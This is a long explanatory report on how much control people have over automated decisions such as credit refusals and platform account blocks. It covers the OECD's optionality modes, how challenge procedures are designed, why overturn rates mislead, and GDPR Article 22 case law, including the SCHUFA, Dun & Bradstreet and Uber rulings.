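# Opt-in, opt-out, challenge, correction and reversal: how much control people have over automated decisions about them

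## What control over an automated decision means, and how it is graded

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an employee makes relying on the software's output. Banks decide on loans this way, social media companies remove posts, welfare agencies claim that people owe them money, and health insurers refuse to pay for treatment. The software may be a machine-learning model trained on past cases, but it is often a points table or a few fixed rules. The deployer is the organisation that uses the software. The affected person is the person the decision is about, who may never use the software or know that it exists.

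In this report, control means what a person can do about an automated decision that affects her. The deployer may need her agreement before using the system on her (opt-in), or she may be free to refuse the system and have her case handled another way (opt-out). After a decision, she may be able to challenge it by asking for a review. She may also be able to have wrong data or a wrong output corrected, or to have the decision reversed after it has taken effect. Laws and company policies grant many different combinations of these powers, so it helps to have a way to grade them.

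### The OECD's four modes

One such grading comes from the OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. In its *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, the OECD (2022) gave policy makers a form for describing a system: whom it affects, in which sector it runs, what data go in, what kind of model it uses and what happens with the output. One entry on the form, "optionality and redress", concerns choice. The OECD defines optionality as the "degree of choice that users or impacted stakeholders have" over whether they are subject to a system's effects, and it distinguishes four modes:

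- Users cannot opt out of the output. The deployer applies the system to everyone, and that is the end of it.
- Users can opt out. The system is the default, but a person can refuse it.
- Users can challenge or correct the output. They take the result as it comes and then dispute it.
- Users can reverse the output ex post, that is, undo it after the event.

The list leaves out opt-in. Both opt-in and opt-out let a person keep the system from making decisions about her, but if she does nothing, the deployer can go ahead only under an opt-out. Because most people leave most defaults alone, the two can produce very different numbers of people subject to the system's decisions.

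The entry is also harder to fill in than it looks. When the OECD tested the form on seven example systems in 2021, the survey offered only two answers on optionality, yet a quarter of the responses were uncertain or blank. For a credit-scoring system, however, more than three quarters of respondents gave the same answer, so a loan is a good case for trying the modes one by one.

### One refused loan, at every grade

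Suppose a self-employed plumber asks her bank for 10,000 euros to replace her van. The bank's scoring system puts her chance of repaying at 85 per cent. The bank lends only above 90 per cent, so it refuses. Her credit file contains a missed payment that belongs to another woman with a similar name.

If the applicant cannot opt out, the bank scores her when she applies and refuses her, and nothing she does afterwards changes the decision. She can go to another bank, and the OECD counts switching to a different system as a way of opting out. But the other bank may well buy the same credit file.

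With an opt-in, the bank must ask the applicant before its software scores her. If she refuses or doesn't answer, a loan officer reads her application instead. The bank can approve or reject the loan either way, so her answer changes only how it decides. If the bank lends only to people who agree to be scored, consent is a condition of the loan and she has no real choice.

With an opt-out, the bank scores everyone who does not object. The applicant has to object before the decision, so she has to know that the bank uses a score. If she objects in time, the loan officer decides instead. He may also refuse her, and if he opens the same credit file, he will find the same false missed payment.

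A challenge starts after the refusal. The applicant asks the bank to look again, and someone with authority to change the decision reviews it. This is human review, in which a person takes a fresh look at one decision, usually at the request of the person affected. The refusal normally stands until the reviewer changes it. The applicant can start the review but does not control its outcome.

The OECD puts correction and challenge in the same mode, though a person can easily get one without the other. Suppose she proves that the missed payment is not hers, and the credit bureau deletes it. The software would now put her chance of repaying at 93 per cent, which is enough for the loan, but she won't get it unless the bank runs the score again. The opposite also happens when a sympathetic reviewer at the bank grants the loan but nobody corrects the file. The next lender she approaches then refuses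 her because of the same error.

Reversal comes last. Half a year later the bank cancels the refusal, perhaps because an ombudsman or a court has told it to, and offers her the money. The deployer, or someone with power over the deployer, reverses the output; an applicant can hardly ever do that herself, although the OECD speaks of users doing it. By then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a worse rate, or turned down work because she had no van. The reversal gets her a loan only from that day on. To make up for the half year she needs restitution, such as a refund of the extra interest or compensation for the lost jobs, which none of the four modes covers.

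### Whether the grades form a ladder

A later mode in this order doesn't always include the earlier ones, so the order is not a ranking from no control to the power to undo everything. One bank might let every applicant choose a loan officer over the software but treat the officer's decision as final. Another might use software to score every applicant, but have signed up to an ombudsman who can cancel any refusal within a year. Which bank gives the plumber more control depends on what she objects to. If she doesn't want software to judge her at all, the first bank gives her more control, because the ombudsman can't prevent that. If she only minds being refused over another woman's debts, the second does, because the ombudsman can cancel the refusal.

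The grades also differ in timing. She has to opt out before she knows the result, when she has little reason to think the system will get her case wrong. A reversal is available only after the decision has taken effect, and some effects can't be undone. In her case, another buyer has taken the van. In other fields, a treatment may have needed to start in March, or a post may have been about an election that is now over. When the harm is permanent, a person is protected only by controls that work before the decision, or by a rule that the decision has no effect until a review is finished. A right to reversal, supposedly the highest grade of control, is then worth no more than the restitution that comes with it.

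The OECD took part of its idea of optionality from a 2020 report by the AI Ethics Impact Group for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which treats these things separately. The group rated how dependent a person is on an algorithmic decision by three factors. "Control" is whether some meaningful human action comes between the output and its effect. "Switchability" is whether a person can change to another system or avoid the algorithm altogether, and how much of a burden that would be. "Redress" is whether she can challenge or correct the decision, and how long that takes. The group then combined dependence with the intensity of the possible harm to sort uses into five classes, from those that need no ethics rating to those where no AI system should be allowed. Separate factors suit the loan example better than a single ladder does, because a bank can do well on redress and badly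 on switchability. But somebody has to decide how much a good appeal makes up for having no way out, and reasonable people will disagree about that.

### Users, affected persons and the human in the loop

Another difficulty is that the OECD's definition of optionality covers "users or impacted stakeholders", but the three modes that grant any power all grant it to "users". The same document defines users as those who use a system for a specific purpose, and impacted stakeholders as those the system affects, whether or not they interact with it. In its example of credit scoring, the user is the bank employee who assesses customers, and the impacted stakeholders include consumers and the regulator that looks after financial stability.

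"Users can opt out" literally refers to whether the loan officer may ignore the score, but the OECD almost certainly meant whether the applicant can opt out. Its worked example rates the credit-scoring system "Not optional / cannot opt out" and also gives it "low autonomy", which the OECD defines as acting only if a human agrees. An employee whose agreement is needed can withhold it, unless the bank has forbidden that, so the person who cannot opt out must be the applicant. The OECD's wording confuses two kinds of control that different people hold.

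Employees of the deployer exercise control through human oversight, which means they supervise the system and can override or stop it. It is usually graded by where the human stands in relation to the "loop" between output and action. The OECD's version, which uses a scale that goes back to aviation, has four levels. At the lowest level of autonomy, the software only shows the loan officer a score, which he can use or ignore. With a human *in* the loop, the software prepares a refusal and the bank sends it only if he agrees. With a human *on* the loop, the refusal goes out unless he vetoes it. With the human *out of* the loop, it goes out without any employee's involvement.

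None of this shows what the plumber can do. In the OECD's example, a human is in the loop but the applicant cannot opt out. A bank could also fully automate its decisions and still let every refused applicant appeal promptly to a person. The two kinds of control are the same only when the affected person is also the user. In the AI Ethics Impact Group's example of a human filter, buying recommended items in an online shop, the human in the loop is the customer herself.

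The employee's place in the loop also doesn't show how much he influences the result. If he approves four hundred refusals an hour, the bank can truthfully report a human in the loop, but each refusal is in substance a solely automated decision, meaning one in which no human involvement could really have changed the outcome. European law covers the two kinds of control in different laws. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person subject to a solely automated decision, while the AI Act's oversight duties concern the people who supervise the system.

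### What a challenge procedure has to settle

Opting in or out is simple to administer because the affected person's own answer settles the matter, but a challenge needs a designed procedure. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) examines what people expect of such a procedure, using responses to a 2019 Australian government discussion paper on AI ethics. The discussion paper made "contestability" a core principle in its own right, and the researchers knew of no earlier framework of its kind that did so. It drew more than 130 written submissions from companies, universities, public bodies and individuals. Lyons and her colleagues read the 116 public submissions and analysed the 65 that touched on contesting or redress. The sample leans towards academics and business, and the people worst affected by automated decisions are mostly absent from it. It is still a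 useful list of the questions such procedures raise, because many of these organisations would have to run them.

The submissions describe much the same sequence of steps but leave nearly everything else open. The person learns that there is a decision and that she can contest it, gets some explanation, finds a clear path to a review, and receives a new decision.

The government's paper described what people could contest as the "use or output of the algorithm". Microsoft thought "algorithm" was too narrow and wanted "AI system". Others wanted to add the training data, the decision rules, the role of any human decision maker, and effects on whole groups, such as discrimination. The plumber can dispute a missed payment with a bank statement, but she has no comparable way to dispute the data the bank used to build its model, as several submitters admitted. Most submitters would also allow challenges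 only to decisions with a "significant" impact. One consumer research centre pointed out that it matters whether the consumer or the company decides what is significant.

The person affected by a decision is the obvious one to challenge it, but many people lack the time, money or knowledge to do so. Some submissions proposed class actions, or challenges by lawyers, public bodies and other groups on a person's behalf. Victoria's information commissioner wanted to extend the right to challenge to people whom an algorithm might affect in future.

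A person can challenge an automated decision before the deployer or before an outside body. Internal review by the deployer is quick, and the deployer can most easily change the result, though Adobe warned that small firms would find such reviews a burden. An ombudsman, regulator, tribunal or court is more independent, but courts are slow and expensive. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes the aim as "a credible second look", with an impartial reviewer and fixed time limits. A bank's own complaints desk probably could not be impartial without some outside check.

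One would expect a successful challenge to lead at least to a new decision. Many of the submissions also asked for compensation, or for a reversal of the effects. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) lists five points at which a challenge can fail, one of which is when a credit bureau admits an error but does not update the record. The others are that the person gets no reason, gets a reason but no evidence with which to test it, has evidence but nowhere to take it, or has somewhere to take it but no published standard by which the reviewer decides. A letter that tells the plumber she was refused for "insufficient credit history" gives her a reason, but no evidence with which to test it.

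A reviewer also has to know whether to check only the input data, check how the software worked, or decide the whole application afresh. Lyons and her colleagues note that each choice raises further questions, such as whether the reviewer may rely on the information the software used. Any review other than a fresh decision requires records. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020) argue in *Contestable Black Boxes* that contesting a decision differs from explaining it, because contesting means establishing afterwards whether the deployer followed the relevant rules in that particular case. The deployer must therefore have kept the inputs as they were when the decision was made and, if the software keeps learning, the version that was running then. If a bank has overwritten both, nobody can reconstruct why it refused an applicant.

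Most submissions wanted the reviewer to be a human. Two academics, Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, wanted a right to human review even where a human had made the original decision with a system's help. They were right, because the human may have contributed little to that decision. But the submissions also pointed out that human reviewers get tired, have their own biases and may be in short supply, and that a right to contest puts the work on the person the decision has already disadvantaged.

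### What counts as a wrong decision

A reviewer who wants to correct errors needs to know what counts as an error, which is less obvious than it sounds for predictions about people. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) first distinguishes contesting a decision from what computer scientists call recourse. Recourse assumes that a refusal is correct and advises the applicant on what she could change, such as paying off a debt, whereas contesting starts from the possibility that the refusal may be wrong. The paper then defines two senses of "wrong".

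Let *y* be 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if she would not. The normatively correct decision is to lend exactly when *y* = 1. The bank cannot see *y*, so it uses the probability *p*(*x*) that someone with her characteristics *x* repays, and lends when *p*(*x*) is above a threshold *τ*. A decision is epistemically correct if it follows this rule using the true *x* and the true *p*. The bank's actual decision may differ, because the bank has only an estimate of *p* and its own record of *x*, and both can be wrong.

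In the plumber's case, *τ* is 0.90. If 0.93, the figure for her clean file, is the true probability, the refusal is epistemically wrong, because a bad record led the bank to break its own rule. The bank would also refuse a man with an accurate file and a true repayment probability of 0.85, and by its own rule it would be right. Yet 85 of every hundred applicants like him would have repaid. Those 85 refusals are normatively wrong, and the bank accepts them in advance to avoid lending to the other 15. He can complain that the threshold is too strict, but that is an argument about policy, and a reviewer whose job is to apply the policy will turn him down.

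Freiesleben and his co-authors name three kinds of evidence that ought to overturn a decision on the deployer's own principles. The first is an incorrect entry, such as a payment wrongly recorded as missed. The second is a set of equally good models that disagree about the person, which suggests that her result depends on an arbitrary choice of model. The third is a fact that the model left out and that would settle the matter. They are sceptical of explanations that software can generate automatically, such as "with 300 euros more a month you would have got the loan", and argue that at best these show that the model errs in some cases similar to hers. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) sets a lower standard, on which evidence is good enough if it shows a serious possibility of error and so justifies a review. The two positions are compatible if the lower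 standard applies to getting a review and the higher one to winning it. A procedure that requires the higher standard before granting a review will turn away people who could have found the evidence only with a reviewer's help.

### How many wrong decisions a procedure corrects

With the idea of a wrong decision in hand, one can ask how much good a challenge procedure does. For the corrections that begin with the affected person, three shares multiply:

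share of wrong decisions corrected = share notified × share of those who challenge × share of those who succeed

Each share is a proportion of the people who remain after the previous step. People count as notified if they learn of the decision and of their right to dispute it. The next share is the proportion of notified people who challenge the decision, and the last is the proportion of challengers who succeed.

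Take invented numbers. A bank wrongly refuses 1,000 people. It properly notifies 80 per cent of them, 10 per cent of those challenge, and 80 per cent of the challengers win:

1,000 × 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 64

The bank corrects only 64 of its 1,000 errors, even though wronged people who challenge win four times out of five. The success rate of challenges is therefore a poor guide to how many errors are corrected. Better reviewing could raise the number corrected to 80 at most, if every wronged person who challenged won. If half of the wronged people who were notified challenged, instead of a tenth, the number would rise to 320 at the same success rate. With shares like these, the way to correct more errors is to get more people to challenge, or to correct errors without waiting for a challenge.

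The formula leaves out errors that a deployer finds and fixes unprompted, and people who avoided an error by opting out beforehand. It gives a correction after two years the same weight as one after two days. It counts individual decisions, so a bank could correct all 64 and still make the same mistake with new applicants. It also requires knowing how many decisions were wrong. For loans, it is nearly impossible to know how many were wrong in the normative sense, because nobody finds out whether the people the bank refused would have repaid. In practice, the count has to be limited to epistemic errors, meaning wrong data or rules that the deployer did not follow.

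### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Deployers and regulators seldom publish the shares that the formula needs. They tend to publish an appeal rate, which is the share of all adverse decisions that people challenge, and an overturn rate, which is the share of challenged decisions that a reviewer changes in the person's favour. The overturn rate can be far from the share of all decisions that are wrong, as more arithmetic on the invented bank shows.

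Suppose the bank refused 10,000 people, 1,000 of them wrongly, an error rate of 10 per cent. As before, 80 of the wrongly refused people challenge and 64 win. The bank also notifies 7,200 of the 9,000 people it refused correctly. If 20 of them challenge and all lose, there are 100 challenges in total and the overturn rate is 64 per cent. If instead 720 of them challenge and all lose, there are 800 challenges and the overturn rate is 8 per cent. That is one in ten of those notified, the same rate as among the wrongly refused people who were notified. The bank's decisions are the same in both cases, and the overturn rate differs only because more correctly refused people challenge in the second.

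Legal scholars have known the general problem for four decades. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) revisits George Priest and Benjamin Klein's 1984 argument that the disputes that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. In their model, the two sides settle when they roughly agree on who would win, and go to trial when their estimates differ by enough to outweigh the extra cost. Estimates differ most in close cases. Suppose both sides misjudge the facts slightly, and their readings lie a fixed distance apart. Near the legal borderline, that distance can mean that one side puts the claimant's chances at 50 per cent and the other at 16. In a hopeless case, the same distance means 2.2 per cent against 0.1, a difference too small to justify the cost of a trial. Clear cases therefore tend to settle, so the cases that reach trial are mostly close ones. Similarly,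 if a bank fixes an obvious mix-up of names after one telephone call, its appeal statistics may leave out its plainest errors.

*The Selection of Disputes at Forty* reports that evidence has largely confirmed the basic point about selection. There is less support for two bolder claims in the 1984 article, that claimants will tend to win about half of trials and that win rates therefore reveal nothing about the law. Win rates do provide some information about the law, but they need careful interpretation.

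*Is There a Selection Effect in Administrative Law?* (Schafer, 2020) cites a 2017 news article on Canadian disability pensions, which reported that nearly half of the denied applicants who appealed were successful. An expert in the article called that rate unacceptable and thought 10 to 20 per cent would be understandable. This criticism makes sense only if the people who appeal resemble those who do not, so that about half of all denials were wrong. That may be true, but the people who appeal may simply have the best cases. Schafer is also cautious about assuming that people can judge their own chances, and points to research on people in Britain who were refused housing and did not seek even an internal review that cost them almost nothing. If exhaustion or confusion keeps people from appealing, many strong cases will never be reviewed, and a low overturn rate would not show that most denials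 were right.

Stewart's own figures need the same caution. He collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among those that had ended, the people affected won 101 of the 109 cases where they had obtained at least some evidence about the system, and 1 of the 11 where they had none. He writes that this difference almost certainly reflects selection, and he does not offer it as proof that access to evidence wins cases. He also coded all the cases himself and counted a settlement of 50,000 dollars or more as a win. The figures therefore do not show that 93 per cent of algorithmic decisions would be overturned if people could see the evidence.

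An overturn rate is good evidence only of what happened to people who challenged a decision. A high rate means that challenging was worthwhile, and it is a reason to worry about the people who didn't. To learn how many of them received a wrong decision, reviewers have to check a random sample of all decisions, including undisputed ones, as carefully as they check challenged ones.

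## The GDPR right not to be subject to a solely automated decision

The European Union's main legal control over automated decisions is Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that seriously affects them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from assessing people's behaviour by automated processing alone, and to a 1995 EU directive that made it a general right. Article 22 covers points tables and fixed rules as well as machine learning, because it depends on the part humans played in the decision, not on how sophisticated the software is.

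### What each paragraph grants

Paragraph 1 applies when three conditions are met: there is a decision about a person, the deployer bases it solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects for her or affects her about as seriously. Cancelling her contract or refusing her a welfare benefit has legal effects. The regulation's explanatory recitals give two examples of similarly serious effects: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention. The bank's refusal to give the plumber a van loan therefore meets the third condition, but whether it was solely automated depends on what the bank's employees did.

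Paragraph 2 contains three exceptions. A deployer may leave the decision to software if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. In its 2017 guidelines, the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), took the view that automation is not "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work as well. An employer with tens of thousands of applicants for one job might pass that test, but a small bank whose loan officer has time to read forty applications a day probably would not.

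Under the safeguards in paragraph 3, a person subject to a decision based on the contract or consent exception can obtain human intervention, state her point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must supply its own safeguards, so they vary from one law to another. Paragraph 4 allows deployers to use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnicity, in these decisions only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

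| Provision | What the person gets | Grade of control |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph 1: the rule | No solely automated decision unless an exception applies | An opt-out, or something stronger if she need not object |
| Paragraph 2(a): contract | No say beforehand | No opt-out, but a challenge afterwards |
| Paragraph 2(b): law | Whatever safeguards that law contains | Depends on the law |
| Paragraph 2(c): explicit consent | A decision by software only if she agrees | Opt-in, with a challenge afterwards |
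| Paragraph 3: safeguards | Human intervention, a chance to state her view, a right to contest | Challenge |

Other parts of the GDPR cover correction and restitution. Article 16 lets a person have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 82 lets them claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Article 12 gives the deployer a month to respond to a request, or up to three in complicated cases. But Article 22 does not suspend a refusal while a reviewer considers it, or set a standard for the reviewer's decision. Freiesleben and colleagues note that legal scholars have called the right to contest "barely articulated".

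### A prohibition or a right to object

Lawyers have read paragraph 1 in two ways. Some read it as a right that a person must invoke, so a bank may automate its refusals until someone objects. Others read it as a ban on solely automated decisions outside the three exceptions, whether or not anyone objects.

The wording of Article 22 favours reading it as a right that a person must invoke, because paragraph 1 speaks of a "right" and the article is in the chapter on the rights of individuals, directly after a right to object. But the article's structure favours reading it as a prohibition. If a bank could automate every decision to which nobody had objected, it would hardly ever need explicit consent, so the consent exception would be almost pointless. The Working Party adopted the prohibition reading in its guidelines. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did the same in December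 2023, holding that paragraph 1 lays down a prohibition in principle and that a person does not have to invoke it.

A prohibition could protect many more people than a right to object. Suppose that 80 per cent of a bank's applicants learn of a right to object and 10 per cent of those use it. Out of every 1,000 applicants, 80 then get a decision by a human. A prohibition covers all 1,000 if the bank obeys it and no exception applies. It also lets a regulator act against a deployer before any applicant has complained.

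Even as a prohibition, Article 22 does not let anyone refuse to be scored by software. A bank complies if a loan officer with real authority looks at the score and then decides. In that case, paragraph 1 does not help an applicant who does not want a machine to score her at all, although other parts of the GDPR may.

### When a credit score is itself the decision

The 2023 SCHUFA judgment is named after Germany's best-known credit bureau, which estimates how likely people are to repay and supplies the result to lenders, who then decide whether to lend. A lender refused a loan to an applicant, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the bureau to disclose the data it held and to delete entries that OQ considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined how it calculated scores in general, but withheld the factors and their weights as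 a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders took the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint, and an administrative court in Wiesbaden asked the CJEU whether the score could itself be a decision under Article 22.

The CJEU held that calculating a score can itself be a "decision" if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The Wiesbaden court had found that a score that was too low led to a refusal in almost every case. The CJEU read "decision" this broadly because a narrower reading would leave a gap. If only the lender's refusal counted, the lender would owe the applicant an explanation it could not give, because it did not know how the bureau had arrived at the score. The bureau, which did know, would owe her nothing.

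Rijo points out that the ruling brought credit bureaus as well as lenders under Article 22. A bureau whose scores determine the outcome must now qualify for one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German statute on scoring was a valid authorisation.

The test is awkward because it depends on how the bureau's customers use the score. A bureau might sell the same score of 85 per cent to two banks. The first bank refuses everyone below 90, so the score is a solely automated decision. At the second, a loan officer weighs the score against the applicant's accounts and order book, so it is only information. The applicant cannot tell which kind of bank she is dealing with, and the bureau may not know either.

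### What explanation a deployer owes

People can contest a decision only if they know something about it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore entitles a person to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision about her. The CJEU settled what that phrase means in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria found CK insufficiently creditworthy. CK asked how the check worked, and Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrecy. An Austrian court found that the company had not explained enough, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing that ruling thought the company had since explained enough. CK sued again, and the administrative court in Vienna referred questions to the CJEU.

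The CJEU ruled that a person can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to her data to get the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a company cannot just send her a complicated formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because most people could not use either. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result. It linked the right to an explanation to Article 22, because a person who does not understand a decision cannot usefully state her view or contest it.

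The ruling requires a company that considers some of the information a trade secret to give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. National law may not impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, as an Austrian provision did. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply a proper explanation. By then CK had spent years in litigation and had won only an explanation, not a new decision.

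### When human involvement is only symbolic

A deployer can avoid Article 22 entirely by involving a human in the decision. A set of rulings by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023 centred on how much that person has to do. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, many of them British, had sued in the Netherlands. Some had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and wanted to know how the company had reached that conclusion. Uber answered that the decisions were not solely automated because employees in a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021.

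The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the employees' part to be much more than symbolic. Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, and nobody had discussed the allegations with the drivers in person. The court ordered Uber to explain its automated decisions, and in the Ola case it required information about automated fraud scores and driver profiles, among other things. Its approach follows the Working Party's guidelines, under which a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. In practice, a company that relies on human involvement has to prove what the humans did, which the driver could not find out alone.

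In a much larger case that followed, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about it. Complaints from 171 French drivers started the investigation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026). The Dutch authority treated Article 22 as a prohibition and did not ask whether each driver had objected. It found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary blocks for suspected fraud and in temporary and permanent blocks for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French authority.

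Uber has appealed. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says its policies include human reviews and a chance to dispute suspensions, as Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But if a person reviews a block only after it has taken effect, the block was still automated. The review would be one of the safeguards in paragraph 3, which make an automated decision lawful only if the company can also rely on an exception.

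Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because the company deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, and excludes fraud suspensions, which Uber describes as usually brief. A driver suspended for a week still loses a week's income, which the fine does not repay. Sterling reports that PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. The EU has since adopted separate rules for platform workers in its Platform Work Directive.

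### Why an explanation may not win a challenge

Suppose the bank gives the plumber the kind of explanation the CJEU described, telling her that it would have approved the loan if she had earned 300 euros more a month. She now understands the refusal better. Freiesleben and colleagues are sceptical of such explanations, based on a comparison of three common kinds with the intuitions people use to judge them.

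When a bank tells a refused applicant that it would have approved her with 300 euros more, it is giving a counterfactual explanation, which describes a very similar case with a different result. She may reply that two nearly identical applicants should get the same decision. If she is right, the bank's software must be wrong about one of them, but that may be the imaginary applicant it would approve, in which case the bank was right to refuse her. She may also be wrong about the principle, since a bank has a good legal reason to treat applicants aged 17 and 18 differently even when they are nearly identical.

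Another method, LIME, runs the model on invented cases similar to the applicant's and fits a simple linear formula to the results. Suppose the formula shows that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chance of approval. If that is as absurd as it looks, the model's probability estimates are wrong for at least some cases like hers. But an estimate can be wrong without changing any decision. If the model puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 80 per cent and the true figure is 86, a bank with a threshold of 90 refuses either way.

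Freiesleben and colleagues reach a similar result for anchors, a method that looks for a few characteristics that determine the model's output for nearly everyone like the applicant. Almost every predictive model is wrong in some cases, so a reviewer can accept that this one errs in cases like hers and still leave the refusal in place. Explanations can still help her decide where to start looking.

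### Three kinds of evidence that should overturn a decision

One of the three kinds of evidence that Freiesleben and colleagues would accept instead is disagreement between equally good models, or *predictive multiplicity*. It arises because building a machine-learning model involves many arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training. If the bank repeats the process with different choices, it gets models that perform about equally well overall but may differ on individual applicants.

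Say the bank trains 100 such models, of which 70 would refuse the plumber and 30 would approve her. Her correct decision, given her true data and the bank's threshold, is one or the other. If it is a refusal, 30 of the models are wrong about her, and if it is an approval, 70 are. A model picked at random from this process therefore has at least a 30 per cent chance of being wrong about her. In general:

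probability that the decision is wrong ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share of models that refuse)

The result assumes that the bank's data about her are accurate and that it had no good reason to prefer the model it chose. Disagreement between models shows that the refusal depended partly on chance, but somebody still has to decide how much chance is acceptable. It cannot show on its own that a refusal is *probably* wrong, because the smaller share can never exceed one half. The idea is also of little use against a fixed rule or a hand-made points table, which has no training process to repeat.

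*Incorrect feature values*, such as the false missed payment in the plumber's credit file, are easier to understand. To win, she needs to prove that she did not miss the payment and that correcting the error would have changed the result. A bank statement can prove the first. For the second, Freiesleben and colleagues propose "what-if" access, which would let her enter a limited number of alternative inputs and see the model's output. She would enter her file without the missed payment and get 93 per cent, above the threshold of 90. The bank could hardly dismiss that result by calling its model unreliable, since it relied on the same model to refuse her.

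The remaining kind is *overruling evidence*, a relevant fact that is missing from the model's inputs. The plumber might have a signed contract for two years of maintenance work with a housing association, while the model uses only past income. The bank's decision may be correct given the data it uses. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a decision maker makes the best possible use of its information, adding more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. That is a good reason to let her submit the contract, but it doesn't establish how much weight the contract should get, and the bank probably has no model that could estimate this. She therefore has to persuade a human reviewer, who cannot help her if they are only allowed to rerun the software.

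Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR already gives people rights to such evidence. They connect the right to state one's view with submitting overlooked facts, and the duty to explain with what-if access and information about disagreeing models. They also rely on a recital under which deployers should correct inaccurate data and minimise errors. Their argument is strongest for wrong data, because a person can already demand a copy of her data and have mistakes corrected. It is weakest for disagreeing models, because a bank that has trained one model would have to train dozens more to produce the evidence, and the CJEU's suggestion about explaining the effect of different data falls well short of requiring that.

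Deployers can object that all this is expensive and that what-if access may expose valuable information about their models. An applicant might also use it to find out which false answer would get her the loan. Limiting the number of queries would reduce both risks, but it would also limit what an honest applicant can discover. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest may be meaningless without such evidence, and they question whether a deployer that cannot support a real challenge should automate the decision.

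### Letting the affected person direct the inquiry

Stewart draws on the law of procedure to propose nearly the same tool, which he calls "counterfactual interrogation rights". When a deployer explains a decision, it chooses what to disclose. Under Stewart's proposal, the affected person would choose what to test by submitting altered inputs and seeing whether the outcome changes, and she could use the answers in her appeal. She would not see inside the model, and she would not have to file a lawsuit first. Courts can already force companies to hand over documents, but only after formal proceedings have begun, and most disputes about automated decisions never get that far. In fields where open access is risky, licensed representatives would run the tests for her.

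Stewart gives several reasons why people need such a right more when software makes the decision than when a human does. A lawyer can cross-examine a loan officer but not a scoring model. A model's results are also exact, so a person who scored 0.73 and needed 0.80 can test which change would have closed the gap.

One of his cases shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid 365,000 dollars to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its hiring software rejected older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, an applicant was turned down, applied again with a later date of birth and got an interview. This amounted to a what-if test, which she could run only because the company accepted a second application. By contrast, Eric Loomis had no way to verify his COMPAS score, which estimated his risk of reoffending,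 yet the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld its use in his sentencing in 2016.

People with evidence can still lose. Stewart's collection of legal cases includes six against online platforms in which the courts had full information about the algorithms. The people affected lost all six because a US statute, Section 230, protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Testing a model with altered inputs also misses some errors. It can uncover wrong data or a model that reacts to age, but if a model underestimates everyone with the plumber's accurate profile, entering that profile again will produce the same refusal. She would then need evidence from other models or from how similar borrowers actually repaid.

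### What is known about use

The GDPR does not require deployers to publish how many people ask for human intervention or how many succeed. Requests under paragraph 3 go to the deployer, so outsiders mostly see the few disputes that reach a court or a regulator, and these are a poor guide to the total. The 171 French drivers joined a collective complaint by a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, but the regulators' announcements do not include the number of drivers who lost access to their accounts and did nothing. Stewart's collection cannot serve as a count of Article 22 requests either, because it covers litigation under many different laws.

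Even a full count of requests would be hard to interpret, because a low number could mean that deployers comply or that people do not know what to ask for. If Article 22 is a prohibition, it can protect people who have never heard of it, as when a bank hires loan officers to avoid breaking the law. Rijo writes that most people discover an automated decision through the right of access in Article 15, and the drivers' attempts to obtain their data eventually led to the Uber fine.

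### The pending EU reform

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. It would replace the right in Article 22 not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would also make clear that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could make it.

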